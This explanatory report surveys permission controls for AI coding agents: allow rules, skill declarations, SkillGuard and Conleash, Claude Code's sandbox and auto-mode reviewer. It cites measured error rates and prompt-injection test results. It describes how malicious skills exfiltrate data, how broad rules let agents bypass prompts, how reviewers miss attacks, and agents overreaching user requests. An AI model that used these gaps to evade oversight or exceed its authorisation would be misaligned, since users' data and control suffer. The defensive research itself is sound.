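A rule that allows an interpreter by name doesn't limit what the agent can do with it, because the code to run is one of the arguments. A short Python program can read files, contact websites, delete folders or start other programs. The agent can write such a program itself and run it without a permission prompt.

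A separate "never" rule may not prevent this. Guidance from the University of Vermont explains that an agent can open a file through Claude Code's own file tools or through a program it starts from the shell, and that a control on one route doesn't automatically cover the other. A rule that stops the file tool from reading saved passwords could therefore still let Python read them. Similarly, according to course slides from UT Austin, permission rules determine when an interactive session pauses but not what running code can reach.

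The rule that allows the script to run on any folder is the most useful of the three, since it covers the monthly job without allowing other Python programs. It would still allow the altered script to run. An agent allowed to edit files could also change the script and then run it under that rule.

Claude Code now suspends allow rules this broad when its automated reviewer is on, because they would let commands skip the review. The rules stay in the user's settings and apply again if the user switches to another mode.

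### Why a rule that suits one case can fail the next

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of sensible approvals that together allow a data leak. To answer a customer's question about a product, an agent needs to email a brochure and search the sales folder for prices, so the user chooses "always allow" for both the email and search tools. Later, the agent uses the search tool on the user's whole home folder and finds sensitive files, which it compresses and emails to someone outside the company. The host doesn't ask about any of this because both tools are already approved by name.

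Limiting the search rule to the sales project might not stop the tool from searching elsewhere. Li, Khabra and colleagues point out that such a limit in Claude Code can control when the rule applies without restricting where the tool may search.

"Never" rules can also be wrong for a later case. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) describes a rule that stops an agent from sending passport details to any website except a recognised airline's. The rule would block someone who wanted to book through a specialist travel service, but would be too loose for someone who never wanted to share their passport details. Michael and Roesner argue that a developer can't choose one rule for everybody, because the right rule depends on the user and the situation.

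An exception would help the traveller, but not every host supports one. Claude Code checks deny rules first, however specific the other rules are. If the user of `invoice-sheet` denied all web requests, an allow rule for the exchange-rate website would have no effect.

Adding more rules creates a different problem because the rules can overlap. *AC4A* (2026) describes a system that lets users request access in ordinary language, such as permission to see July's calendar, and then check the formal rule the software produces. If two rules cover the same month, removing one may leave the access in place, so the user has to keep track of the overlap.

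### Can software learn the rules from the user's decisions?

Software could infer rules from people's earlier answers instead of asking people to write them. Wu, Yang and colleagues studied this with 205 online participants in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025). On a website, participants imagined training a personal assistant and decided which data it should share in various situations, including some about health, finance and entertainment.

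The team then built a predictor that combined two methods. One gave a language model examples of the user's own decisions on past requests and had it predict the user's decisions on new ones. The other used the answers of participants who had made similar choices. Together they predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. With no history from the user, accuracy was 66.9%, and decisions from one to four earlier requests improved it by 10.8%.

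At 85.1% accuracy, the assistant would get about 15 of every 100 decisions wrong. Acting only on high-confidence predictions raised accuracy to 94.4%, but would leave the user to answer the rest. Five or six of every 100 of those predictions would still be wrong, and sending a bank statement to the wrong company does much more harm than an unnecessary prompt.

Researchers also measure a predictor's accuracy against what people chose, which isn't always what they needed. Wu, Yang and colleagues found that participants often shared too much or too little. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A predictor that approved every request would match 97% of Claude Code users' decisions, even though it would never block an action.

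A refusal can also be hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If a user simply refuses to let an agent send an email, the refusal doesn't show whether they objected to the recipient or to sending email at all.

*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) compared six permission assistants in three scenarios. Yan describes one that turned a single decision into a broader rule, which might not fit a later case. No design was best in every setting. Because the users were simulated, the results are better evidence of how the designs can behave under different patterns of answers than of how people would answer.

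### Limiting a rule to what the user approved

Li, Khabra and colleagues built Conleash, a system that lets the user choose how far an approval extends. When the agent asks to search a file for prices, the prompt offers options such as allowing searches of that file only or of anything in the sales folder. If the user chooses the folder, later searches inside it run without a prompt, but a search of the home folder triggers a new one.

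Conleash describes each tool call by four properties: where the data comes from (*s*), where it goes (*d*), whether it is sensitive (*t*), and what the call does (*e*), such as reading, writing or deleting. A new call is within an approved rule, marked here with a prime, only if it is no broader on any of the four:

(*s*, *d*, *t*, *e*) ⊑ (*s*′, *d*′, *t*′, *e*′) if and only if *s* ⊑ *s*′, *d* ⊑ *d*′, *t* ⊑ *t*′ and *e* ⊑ *e*′

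The symbol ⊑ means "is no broader than". If a rule allows reading the sales folder, a call that deletes a file there fails on *e* but passes on the other three.

Users can also write absolute limits in ordinary language, such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients". A language model translates the sentence into a formal rule, and Conleash blocks any call it recognises as a violation, whatever else the user has allowed. It also tracks sensitive data from one call to the next, so compressing a private file before emailing it wouldn't remove the restriction.

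Li, Khabra and colleagues tested Conleash on 984 sequences of tool calls that a model generated and the team checked. Conleash made the right decision on 98.2% of the steps. The team also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, which contained 1,435 calls, and judged that 291 of the calls went beyond what the user had approved. Conleash caught 278 of these (95.5%), Claude Code's automated reviewer caught six, and "Always allow" caught none.

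The comparison with the automated reviewer is easy to misread because the reviewer looks for dangerous actions, whereas the test counted any step outside an earlier approval, including harmless ones. The test also used Conleash's own definition of a boundary to decide which steps counted. The results show that Conleash can enforce that definition, which is useful if the user's approvals reflect what they want.

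Asking the user at each of the 291 crossings would mean roughly six prompts per session, compared with about 29 for asking at every call. Six prompts could still cause approval fatigue.

A small user study suggests that people like narrower choices. Sixteen participants used both Conleash and ordinary tool-level prompts, and 15 preferred Conleash. Participants chose a limited "always allow" for 46.3% of decisions with Conleash, compared with 13.3% for the unlimited version in the ordinary interface. Before the study, 13 of the 16 said they used "always allow" just to dismiss prompts.

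They also wrote 48 absolute limits, and Conleash enforced 45. The failures included instructions too vague for it to enforce, such as "don't touch my photos". Its rule language also can't express some precise limits, such as "allow for today" or a ban on inviting people from outside the company to a meeting.

These figures don't show whether participants refused the right actions when Conleash asked again. Yan's participants approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that their "ask" rules referred to them. Detecting that an agent has crossed a boundary may therefore achieve little if the user then approves the action.

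Conleash also evaluates a call by its tool definition and arguments. It could detect that `invoice-sheet` was about to run on a different folder, but not that the script had changed. To block the second website, a rule would need information about what the script does after it starts.

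## What should a skill or tool declare, and does anything enforce it?

Whoever wrote `invoice-sheet` knows which website the script contacts and could list it in a permission declaration. This is a machine-readable list of the files, network addresses, commands and data that a skill or tool needs, as stated by its author. Whether it protects the user depends on what the host does with it. The skills format has one similar field, `allowed-tools`, but in Claude Code it removes permission prompts without restricting anything.

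### Descriptions, requests and limits

An interface can show three kinds of statement about a skill. The table gives an example of each, using `rates.example` as the exchange-rate website.

| Kind of statement | Where it comes from | Example | If the script contacts a second website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | The author | "Gets exchange rates from rates.example" | The connection succeeds |
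| Request | The author | "Needs access to rates.example" | The connection succeeds unless the host enforces the list |
| Limit | The host or the operating system | "Can contact only rates.example" | The connection fails |

The line "Network: rates.example" on an installation page could mean any of the three. Phone users have some reason to assume it is a limit. Pandey and colleagues point out that phones enforced their permission lists, so an app couldn't use what it hadn't requested. Similarly, according to Li and colleagues, a ChatGPT plugin could perform only the operations in its manifest, a file that reviewers had checked.

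An MCP server's author can label a tool "read-only", but the label alone doesn't stop the tool from deleting files. A host that skips the permission prompt for every tool with this label lets the author decide when the user is asked. A host can enforce the tool's argument schema by rejecting calls that don't fit it, but the schema doesn't control what the server's code does with the arguments. Li and colleagues rate MCP's declarations as partial protection because enforcement depends on the host behaving correctly.

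### What `allowed-tools` does

The Agent Skills specification describes this field in two slightly different ways. Its summary of the header fields calls it a list of "pre-approved tools the skill may use", which could suggest that the skill may use no others. The fuller entry describes them only as "tools that are pre-approved to run". Its example, `Bash(git:*) Bash(jq:*) Read`, covers any `git` or `jq` command and the tool that reads files.

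Pandey and colleagues, citing Anthropic's documentation, explain that the tools listed in a Claude Code skill's `allowed-tools` field run without a prompt during the turn that invokes the skill, and that all other tools stay available. If the author of `invoice-sheet` adds `allowed-tools: Bash(python:*)` to the header, that rule is as broad as the Python rule in the previous section, but the skill's author has written it and it applies for everyone who installs the skill. A long, explicit list removes more prompts than a short one, even though it may look more careful.

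Users and their employers keep some control. For skills that Claude Code downloads from a user's claude.ai account, Anthropic says the grant goes through the normal permission flow and an organisation can set Claude Code to ignore it. To control which tools the agent can use, Anthropic directs users to permission rules, hooks (commands the host runs at fixed points, such as before a tool call) and the tool lists of subagents (helper agents with their own instructions).

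Even people who write about skills mistake the `allowed-tools` field for a limit, and an ordinary user could easily do the same. A skill published on SkillsMP states that skills "can restrict tool access using allowed-tools". Its example, `safe-reader`, is described as "Read-only file operations" and lists three tools for reading and searching files. In Claude Code, those three would run without prompts, but the tools for editing files would remain available. Li and colleagues, writing about the security of skills, describe an author who restricts a skill through its optional header fields.

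The specification warns that other hosts may treat the field differently. Li and colleagues report that Anthropic's own Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, doesn't read it at all. A skill running there gets whatever tools the host's developer has granted. Developers have a separate SDK setting, `allowed_tools`, but Anthropic explains that it too controls whether a call is approved, not whether the tool is available. In December 2025, Willison called the skills specification "quite heavily under-specified" and gave this field as one of his examples.

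### How accurate are authors' declarations?

Most skill authors leave out the field that lists tools. Pandey and colleagues could read the headers of 6,061 listings, and 770 of those (12.7%) listed any tools. The team compared those lists with what each skill's files would let an agent do, across five classes of capability that included running commands, reading files and sending data over the network.

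| Declaration compared with the skill's files | Listings | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 166 | 22% |
| Left something out | 300 | 39% |
| Listed something the files didn't call for | 147 | 19% |
| Did both | 157 | 20% |

Skill authors most often left shell commands and network access out of their declarations. When they declared something the skill didn't seem to need, it was most often file reading. A model inferred each skill's capabilities, so some mismatches may be the model's errors.

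In a host that treats the field as Claude Code does, leaving out a tool the skill needs misleads anyone who reads the list, but the host still prompts the user for that tool. Listing a tool the skill doesn't need removes the prompts for it, and 304 of the 770 listings included at least one such tool.

Authors filled in the field for 17.7% of listings on ClawHub and 9.9% on skillsmp, but 88% of the ClawHub declarations left something out, compared with 31% on skillsmp. A marketplace that simply required a declaration could therefore get many inaccurate ones.

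The field also has no way to express access to passwords, keys or environment variables (settings that often contain passwords for other services). The nearest alternative is `compatibility`, a free-text field for what a skill needs to run. One of the specification's examples is "Requires git, docker, jq, and access to the internet". Software can't reliably check that text against the skill's files. Pandey and colleagues cite four proposals in the standard's own repository for fields that would cover credentials, environment access and other permissions.

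### A declaration for `invoice-sheet`

The following declaration uses an invented format and covers everything the original script does.

```
reads:      the folder the user chooses
runs:       scripts/build_sheet.py
contacts:   rates.example, for exchange rates
writes:     invoices.xlsx, in the chosen folder
passwords and keys:  none
anything else:       refuse
```

The table tests it against three actions, first on a host that only displays the declaration and then on one that enforces it.

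| Action by the script | Displayed only | Enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Needed: gets the day's rates from `rates.example` | Runs | Runs |
| Excessive: sends a copy of every invoice to a second website | Runs | Blocked |
| Harmful within the declared access: adds customers' names and amounts to its request to `rates.example` | Runs | Runs |

The third action uses only access that the skill needs. The script has to read the invoices and send the website something, such as a currency and a date. A stricter line could allow only those two items, but then the host would have to inspect the contents of every request.

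A declaration can be useful even on a host that only displays it, because a marketplace could compare it with the script before listing the skill. The declaration would also help someone choose settings for a sandbox. Li and colleagues argue that neither a user nor an auditing tool can tell whether a skill's isolation is adequate if its author never had to state what the skill needs.

### How a host could enforce the list

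Checking tool calls isn't enough to enforce the `contacts` line, because the website appears only in the script. The host has to examine the script beforehand or restrict it while it runs. SkillGuard, a system by Pan and colleagues, examines it beforehand. It gives each skill a manifest that lists capabilities such as reading files or posting data to the web. Each entry is marked "allow", "confirm" or "deny", and can include a constraint, such as "only inside the project folder".

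When the agent calls a tool, SkillGuard works out which capability the call uses and looks it up in the manifest, the host's default rules and the user's earlier approvals. A session-wide approval keeps its original constraints. For a shell command, a second model reads the command and any scripts it runs, and lists the capabilities they require. SkillGuard blocks the command if this analysis fails.

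In one test, a skill for editing Word documents included an extra instruction to run `file_backup.py`. The script would have sent the document to an attacker's server. SkillGuard blocked the script because it needed to post data to the web, which the manifest didn't declare.

The same check would probably stop the altered `invoice-sheet`, because SkillGuard treats posting data separately from fetching a page. But a script can also send data in the address of a page it fetches, and a well-disguised script might mislead the model that reads it.

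Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on 50 skills. Each had two malicious versions, one with the harmful instruction blended into the text and one with it inserted openly. They ran these on three hosts with relatively small models. The figures for legitimate tasks come from the runs with blended instructions.

| Host | Attacks that succeeded, of 100 | With SkillGuard | Legitimate tasks completed | With SkillGuard |
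|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 67 | 45 | 39 of 42 | 39 of 42 |
| Codex | 36 | 10 | 40 of 41 | 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code | 5 | 3 | 29 of 41 | 29 of 41 |
| All three | 108 of 300 | 58 of 300 | 108 of 124 | 100 of 124 |

SkillGuard cut the number of successful attacks by nearly half. Codex completed a fifth fewer legitimate tasks, which accounted for the entire net loss across the agents. Pan and colleagues suggest that SkillGuard may have blocked operations that the unfinished tasks needed but the manifests didn't list. Token use rose by 24.7% on average. Runs took 92% longer on Codex and 42% longer on Gemini CLI, but 43% less time on Claude Code, which tended to stop when SkillGuard blocked something.

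The manifests were probably better than most skill authors would write, which may have made the results look better. Two researchers independently wrote one for each skill from its harmless version, sometimes after running it, and then settled their differences. But the test also approved every declared action that would have needed the user's confirmation. A real user might refuse some attacks, so Pan and colleagues call their results a lower bound. Anthropic's testers rarely refused dangerous commands, so user refusals might improve the results only slightly.

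Some of the attacks that got past SkillGuard resemble the third action in the `invoice-sheet` test. A malicious email skill forwarded every message in the inbox to an outside address, using the same permissions it needed to send ordinary mail. Another skill replaced politically sensitive words in a document it had permission to edit. Pan and colleagues propose adding lists of permitted websites. That would stop a script from sending mail through an unknown service, but a skill could still forward messages through the user's normal email service, so the host would also need to limit recipients. Neither restriction would prevent a skill from making harmful changes to a document it is allowed to edit.

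Other systems restrict different things. AgentBound, as Pan and colleagues describe it, gives each MCP server a manifest modelled on Android's and enforces it while the server runs. It doesn't cover the instructions that a skill adds to the model's context. Progent checks individual tool calls against rules that a developer can program. SkillScope is meant to limit skills to the privileges they need. According to Pandey and colleagues, it first picks out candidates with a graph-based analysis and then replays tasks to check them, and its developers ran 16,743 user tasks on skills from skillsmp and ClawHub.

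### Should a host work like an operating system?

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) argues that hosts should borrow their protections from operating systems, which are designed to enforce their limits even when a user is careless or deceived. The paper compares the language model to that untrusted user and the host to the kernel, the core of an operating system that controls access to files and hardware. It compares tools to the requests that programs make to the kernel, and skills to the programs themselves.

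A limit therefore has to hold whatever the model outputs. Many agents put safety rules, such as never revealing a password, in the model's instructions, but the model has to interpret those rules, and later text can override them. Pirch and colleagues want skills to declare their permissions and the host to enforce them at every tool call. One of their examples, a spreadsheet skill that shouldn't need unrestricted shell access, is similar to `invoice-sheet`.

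Operating systems can enforce such limits because almost every attempt to read a file goes through the same request to the kernel, so one check covers every program. An agent has no single route like this, and a malicious skill can replace a trusted tool with its own. Pirch and colleagues recommend that hosts bind each tool name to a specific program, check the arguments, and send sensitive operations through a few narrow routes.

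They tried 16 attacks on four personal agents, using the recommended default settings where possible, and counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three attempts. All 16 worked on OpenClaw. NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a container, was vulnerable to 11. IronClaw and Nanobot were each vulnerable to seven, but four of the attacks didn't apply to IronClaw and one didn't apply to Nanobot, usually because the agent lacked the feature under attack. On all four agents, one user could obtain another user's data, and an attacker could make the agent message people it wasn't meant to contact.

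The results show that partial protection leaves gaps. However, none of the four agents had the full design that Pirch and colleagues recommend. IronClaw comes closest to a permission system, with four broad permissions for its sandboxed tools. The study left out coding agents such as Claude Code, whose tools and permissions are more tightly controlled.

The comparison with operating systems is weakest for the model's context. An operating system keeps each program's memory separate, but all four agents put trusted instructions and untrusted data in one context. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call a fresh context with only the data it needs. None of the four agents did this. With separate contexts, a skill that uses results from several tools would still need a way to combine them.

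### Would authors declare too much?

Evidence from other platforms suggests that skill authors would declare too much if hosts enforced declarations. Pandey and colleagues cite studies of Android apps, browser extensions and voice assistants, all of which found that developers tended to ask for more access than they needed. Skill authors currently more often declare too little, and the team thinks this is because nothing stops a skill from using what its author left out. With enforcement, a skill with a missing entry would fail, and its author would have a reason to add that entry and perhaps several others to be safe.

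As one remedy, Pandey and colleagues propose that a marketplace or an independent assessor, rather than the skill's author, list the skill's capabilities. The assessor would work these out from the skill's files, note the evidence for each, and sign the list for that exact version. An author who requested access to passwords for a spreadsheet skill would then have to explain why nothing in the files used that access. The team hasn't built such a system, and warns that an assessor could miss some behaviour.

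The effect of written instructions varies with the model and the request, so it is also hard to list everything they might lead an agent to do. But enforcing a limit doesn't require predicting the agent's actions, because the limit blocks anything undeclared.

People can also identify much of what a skill needs by reading it. Pan and colleagues had two researchers read 1,260 published skills and record each thing the instructions told the agent to act on, such as a file or a web page. They found 1,408 such mentions in 784 of the skills, and all but one fitted categories defined in advance. The researchers' agreement was 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When two of the researchers wrote full manifests for the test skills, agreement rose to 0.91. But the categories are broad. "File" covers both an invoice and a private diary, so choosing the constraints is harder than identifying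 what a skill needs.

Strict limits can break useful skills, as the Codex results show, and enforcing the declarations authors write today would probably break more. When Pandey and colleagues tested skills with declarations, 91 used at least one capability the field can express, and 54 of those used one their authors hadn't listed. Some of that activity may have come from the test agent rather than the skill. But each skill usually ran only once, so longer use could reveal more omissions.

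A host could ask the user about an undeclared action instead of blocking it. Such questions would be rare if the declaration were complete, but a poor one might lead to several in the first session, mostly about access the skill needs. Pirch and colleagues expect approval fatigue to be a problem for any system of this kind, and malicious skills could exploit it.

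## Can an automated reviewer or a sandbox replace the user's approval?

A sandbox and an automated reviewer can each take over many of the decisions that permission prompts leave to users. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that a sandbox controls what a command can access while it runs, and a reviewer controls whether it runs at all. A sandbox can stop `invoice-sheet` from contacting a second website without anyone judging the script, but someone has to list the websites the script may contact. A reviewer doesn't need that list, but it misses some dangerous actions, and the measured miss rate varies widely between tests.

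### What a sandbox limits

Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands and any programs they start. It is off by default, and on Windows it works only inside a Linux environment called WSL2. The table lists its default limits, according to Anthropic's documentation of October 2026.

| Access | Default limit | Effect on `invoice-sheet` |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files | Almost the whole computer | The script can open the invoices, but also the user's photographs |
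| Writing files | The folder the agent is working in, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added | The script can create `invoices.xlsx` |
| Websites | None until someone approves them | The script has to wait before it first contacts `rates.example` |
| The agent's settings and installed skills | No changes | The script can't rewrite itself or another skill |

The operating system enforces these limits on the running program. The script can connect only to a proxy, a separate program that checks the website's name against the approved list. This check doesn't depend on the reason for the connection, so it works equally well against a careless author, a malicious one, or a model that has followed a planted instruction.

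The sandbox would expose the altered `invoice-sheet`. Suppose the user approved `rates.example` earlier and chose "don't ask again". When the new version tries to contact the second website, Claude Code holds the connection and, if the user approves actions manually, shows a prompt naming that website. A stricter setting blocks every unlisted website without a prompt.

The script could still add private data to its requests to `rates.example`, because the proxy normally checks only the website's name. The script could also read saved passwords unless the user blocks access to the files that hold them. A sandbox needs both file and network limits. Anthropic explains that a hijacked agent could leak private files without network limits, and could escape the sandbox and gain network access without file limits.

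Claude Code's own file tools, local MCP servers and hooks run outside this sandbox, so Anthropic considers the sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work. Running the whole host application in a container or virtual machine would separate these parts from the rest of the computer as well.

Codex relies more on its sandbox. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex turns the network off by default and that its automated reviewer checks only requests that go beyond the workspace. The sandbox is therefore the main protection inside the workspace.

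### Why a sandbox needs upkeep

A sandbox can't distinguish a new need from an attack. If the exchange-rate service moves to a new address, the script's request fails just as an attempt to send invoices to a stranger would. Saving the spreadsheet to a shared folder also fails, even if the user wants it there. Someone then has to approve the new website or folder, or add it to the settings. Anthropic describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

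Some programs can't work within the sandbox's limits. Most database drivers, for example, ignore the proxy and so can't connect even to an approved address. Claude Code can rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. The command then needs approval again, and a wrong decision can do more harm because the command runs with the user's full access.

With manual approval, the user sees a prompt marked "unsandboxed". In auto mode, the automated reviewer decides. But according to Anthropic's documentation, an allow rule that matches the command also approves the second attempt, with no prompt. Someone who allowed `build_sheet.py` to avoid a monthly prompt would also have allowed it to run outside the sandbox.

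Users can turn these retries off. They can also make Claude Code refuse to start when the sandbox isn't available. By default, it starts anyway and runs commands without the sandbox, so a user who has turned the sandbox on may still need to check that it is working.

### How Claude Code's automated reviewer works

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with decisions by a language model. Anthropic first offered it to Team customers as a research preview (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). It became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would also default to auto mode on Pro, Max and Team plans a week later. Users can still choose another mode.

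Claude Code applies the user's "deny" and "ask" rules first. Many of the remaining actions run without review, including reading and searching files, commands that match a narrow allow rule, and edits to files in the project folder. The reviewer examines most other actions, such as shell commands, web requests, calls to external tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

Anthropic lets an agent edit project files without review because programmers can inspect the edits with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of files. A folder of invoices usually has no version control. An agent could overwrite a supplier's bill there without review, and the user might have no earlier copy to restore.

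#### What the reviewer judges

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer so that the agent can't talk it into approving something. It also hides the results of earlier calls, where planted instructions usually enter. A separate check looks for such instructions in the results before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if it finds any.

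The reviewer then has to decide whether the user authorised the action. It is meant to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, according to Anthropic's documentation, a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a project's shared history, but a request that names that operation does.

Auto mode blocks some actions whatever the user says. For example, a user who wants to send private data to an outside service has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. For most other risky actions, a specific request from the user is enough. *Ajar* (2026), an independent comparison of agent defences, found that auto mode allowed every call tested when the instruction came from the user's own message. The reviewer is therefore better suited to catching an agent that exceeds a request than to catching a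 harmful request.

#### What happens after a block

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, the run ends. Users can also open a list of recent refusals and let the agent retry one.

This makes a mistaken block fairly cheap. The agent often finds another route, and the user may never need to answer a prompt.

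#### What the reviewer would make of `invoice-sheet`

The reviewer would see a request to put the March invoices in a spreadsheet and a matching command that runs `build_sheet.py` on the March folder. The script came with the skill, so its code appears in neither the user's messages nor the agent's calls, and the altered version would look the same to the reviewer as the original. If the agent had written the script during the session, the reviewer could have read the code in the tool call that created the file.

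Willison describes the same problem when an agent downloads and runs a harmful software package. He doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this, and prefers to limit what agents can access.

Turning on the sandbox gives the reviewer more information. In auto mode, the agent attaches a list of the websites that a sandboxed command needs, and the reviewer assesses the list together with the command. If the script tries to contact a website that isn't on the list, the sandbox refuses the connection and reports which website it blocked. The agent can then add the website to the list and try again. The reviewer now sees an unfamiliar address beside a request about invoices, but not what the script would send there. An approval covers only that one command, so the reviewer has to assess it again the next month.

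### How often does the reviewer make mistakes?

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode in March 2026. Auto mode's reviewer starts with a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If the check flags an action, the model reviews the same information again and reasons about it before deciding.

| | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real tool calls | Real overreach missed, of 52 actions | Synthetic data leaks missed, of 1,000 |
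|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In a session with 200 harmless actions, the quick check alone would block about 17, while the full process would block about one. But the slower step also allows some dangerous actions that the quick check had caught.

The 17% figure represents about nine misses out of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The reviewer's 11% miss rate on planted commands in the study of 1,053 testers falls within that range. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. The figure for data leaks has a narrower range (about 4% to 7%), but it describes attempts that Anthropic generated for the test.

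In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the reviewer wrongly allowed an action, it had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, it might treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

A count of blocks can't show whether the reviewer is right. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include a block, and presents this as evidence that auto mode works. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block.

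#### The comparison of flagged sessions

Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%). "Serious" meant at least 7 on a ten-point scale, equivalent to deleting records from a live database. The gap also appeared at the other severity levels Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, six of which caused serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all six. If they flagged 95 sessions in total in manual mode and 250 in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though harm was equally common. Auto mode sessions might well attract more flags, since they tend to run longer without interruption. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer but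 doesn't establish it.

#### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack auto mode. The reviewer missed 12% of Apollo's attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the user's environment. Anthropic had never seen some of those attacks, so the improvement wasn't limited to known examples.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each against several models, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without a reviewer, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance rather than auto mode's protection.

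The Codex figures show more clearly what a reviewer can add. With full access and no review, 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded (about 137 of 720). With Codex's Auto-review, 5.83% did (about 42), so Auto-review stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The test didn't include either company's own browser safeguards, and OpenAI has since released a new version.

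Attacks may still be possible even if none succeeded in one set of scenarios. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes a late-August report in which the researcher Johann Rehberger attacked Opus 5 in auto mode and succeeded in three of five runs.

### What independent tests found

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests that made the user's goal clear but left the target, extent or risk uncertain. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 such requests about running and maintaining software systems. In response, the agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the team judged whether the user had authorised each one.

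Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%), partly because 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which skip review. Even among the 160 actions it checked, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests, while Anthropic used actions from ordinary work. Anthropic has also changed auto mode since the April test. The result matters most for requests like "delete the old invoices". The user may mean last year's invoices or everything already paid, and a model given only the request and the command can't determine which. A permission prompt that listed the files could let the user decide.

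#### Running the command before judging it

Wu, Chen and colleagues tested dangers that don't appear in the command. They built 102 tasks in which a harmless request leads the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A reviewer that reads only the request and the command can't tell the two apart, as with the two versions of `invoice-sheet`.

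Caper combines a sandbox with a reviewer. It saves a copy of the agent's environment, runs the command there with the network off, and records which files the command changed, which protected files it read and which websites it tried to contact. A model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

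| Approach | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins with a wrongly blocked command |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 71.6% | None |
| Claude Code's auto mode, with a substitute model as reviewer | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's reviewer without the report of effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The third row shows why a stricter reviewer isn't enough. Without evidence of what the tool did, the model prevented much of the harm but also blocked most of the harmless twins. Asking it to predict the effects from the command and its files reduced the harm further, to 3.9%, but it still blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Observing the effects instead nearly eliminated these false alarms.

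The team used an OpenAI model in place of Anthropic's own reviewer, so the auto mode row doesn't measure that reviewer. The agent was a third company's model, and the team built this set of tasks itself. The gap was smaller on SABER, a benchmark by other researchers, where 14.8% of tasks ended in harm with auto mode and 10.0% with Caper inside Claude Code.

Caper's report on the altered `invoice-sheet` would probably list the invoices the script read and its later attempt to contact the second website. The reviewer could then refuse before any data left the computer. But a rollback can't recall data that has already left, so the network has to stay off or limited during the trial run. A script could also behave differently in another run, and neither benchmark included an attacker trying to defeat Caper. Review took about three seconds per command.

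### Why the two user studies seem to disagree

In Yan's experiment, people who were asked to approve each action blocked 5.7 percentage points more of the overreach than people with automated review. But in Anthropic's study, the automated reviewer did far better than the testers.

Unlike auto mode, Yan's reviewer couldn't block anything, so people made all the decisions to block in both groups. The 5.7-point gap is between people who answered 18 prompts and people who answered ten, and with 34 and 44 participants it could easily be due to chance. Yan's experiment doesn't show how much of the overreach a reviewer like auto mode would have blocked.

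It is harder to explain why people stopped about 60% of bad actions in one study and 14% in the other.

| | Yan | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| People | 34 people who don't work in software | 1,053 paid testers in a coding study |
| Bad actions | 7 of 18 | One planted command per session |
| Wording | Plain language, with any recipient, data or amount | A shell command |
| Number of prompts | 18 | More than 50 before the planted command in some sessions |
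| What counted as bad | Going beyond the user's request | A clearly dangerous command |

The share of bad actions probably made a large difference. The number of prompts can explain only part of the gap, because testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

The wording of a prompt may matter as much as the number of harmless prompts before it. Yan's participants could read that the assistant wanted to announce their trip publicly, whereas the testers had to work out a command's effect from its text. Technical experience should have helped the testers, so the difference in people probably doesn't explain their lower score. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to show the same dangerous action to similar people and vary only the wording or only the number of earlier harmless prompts.

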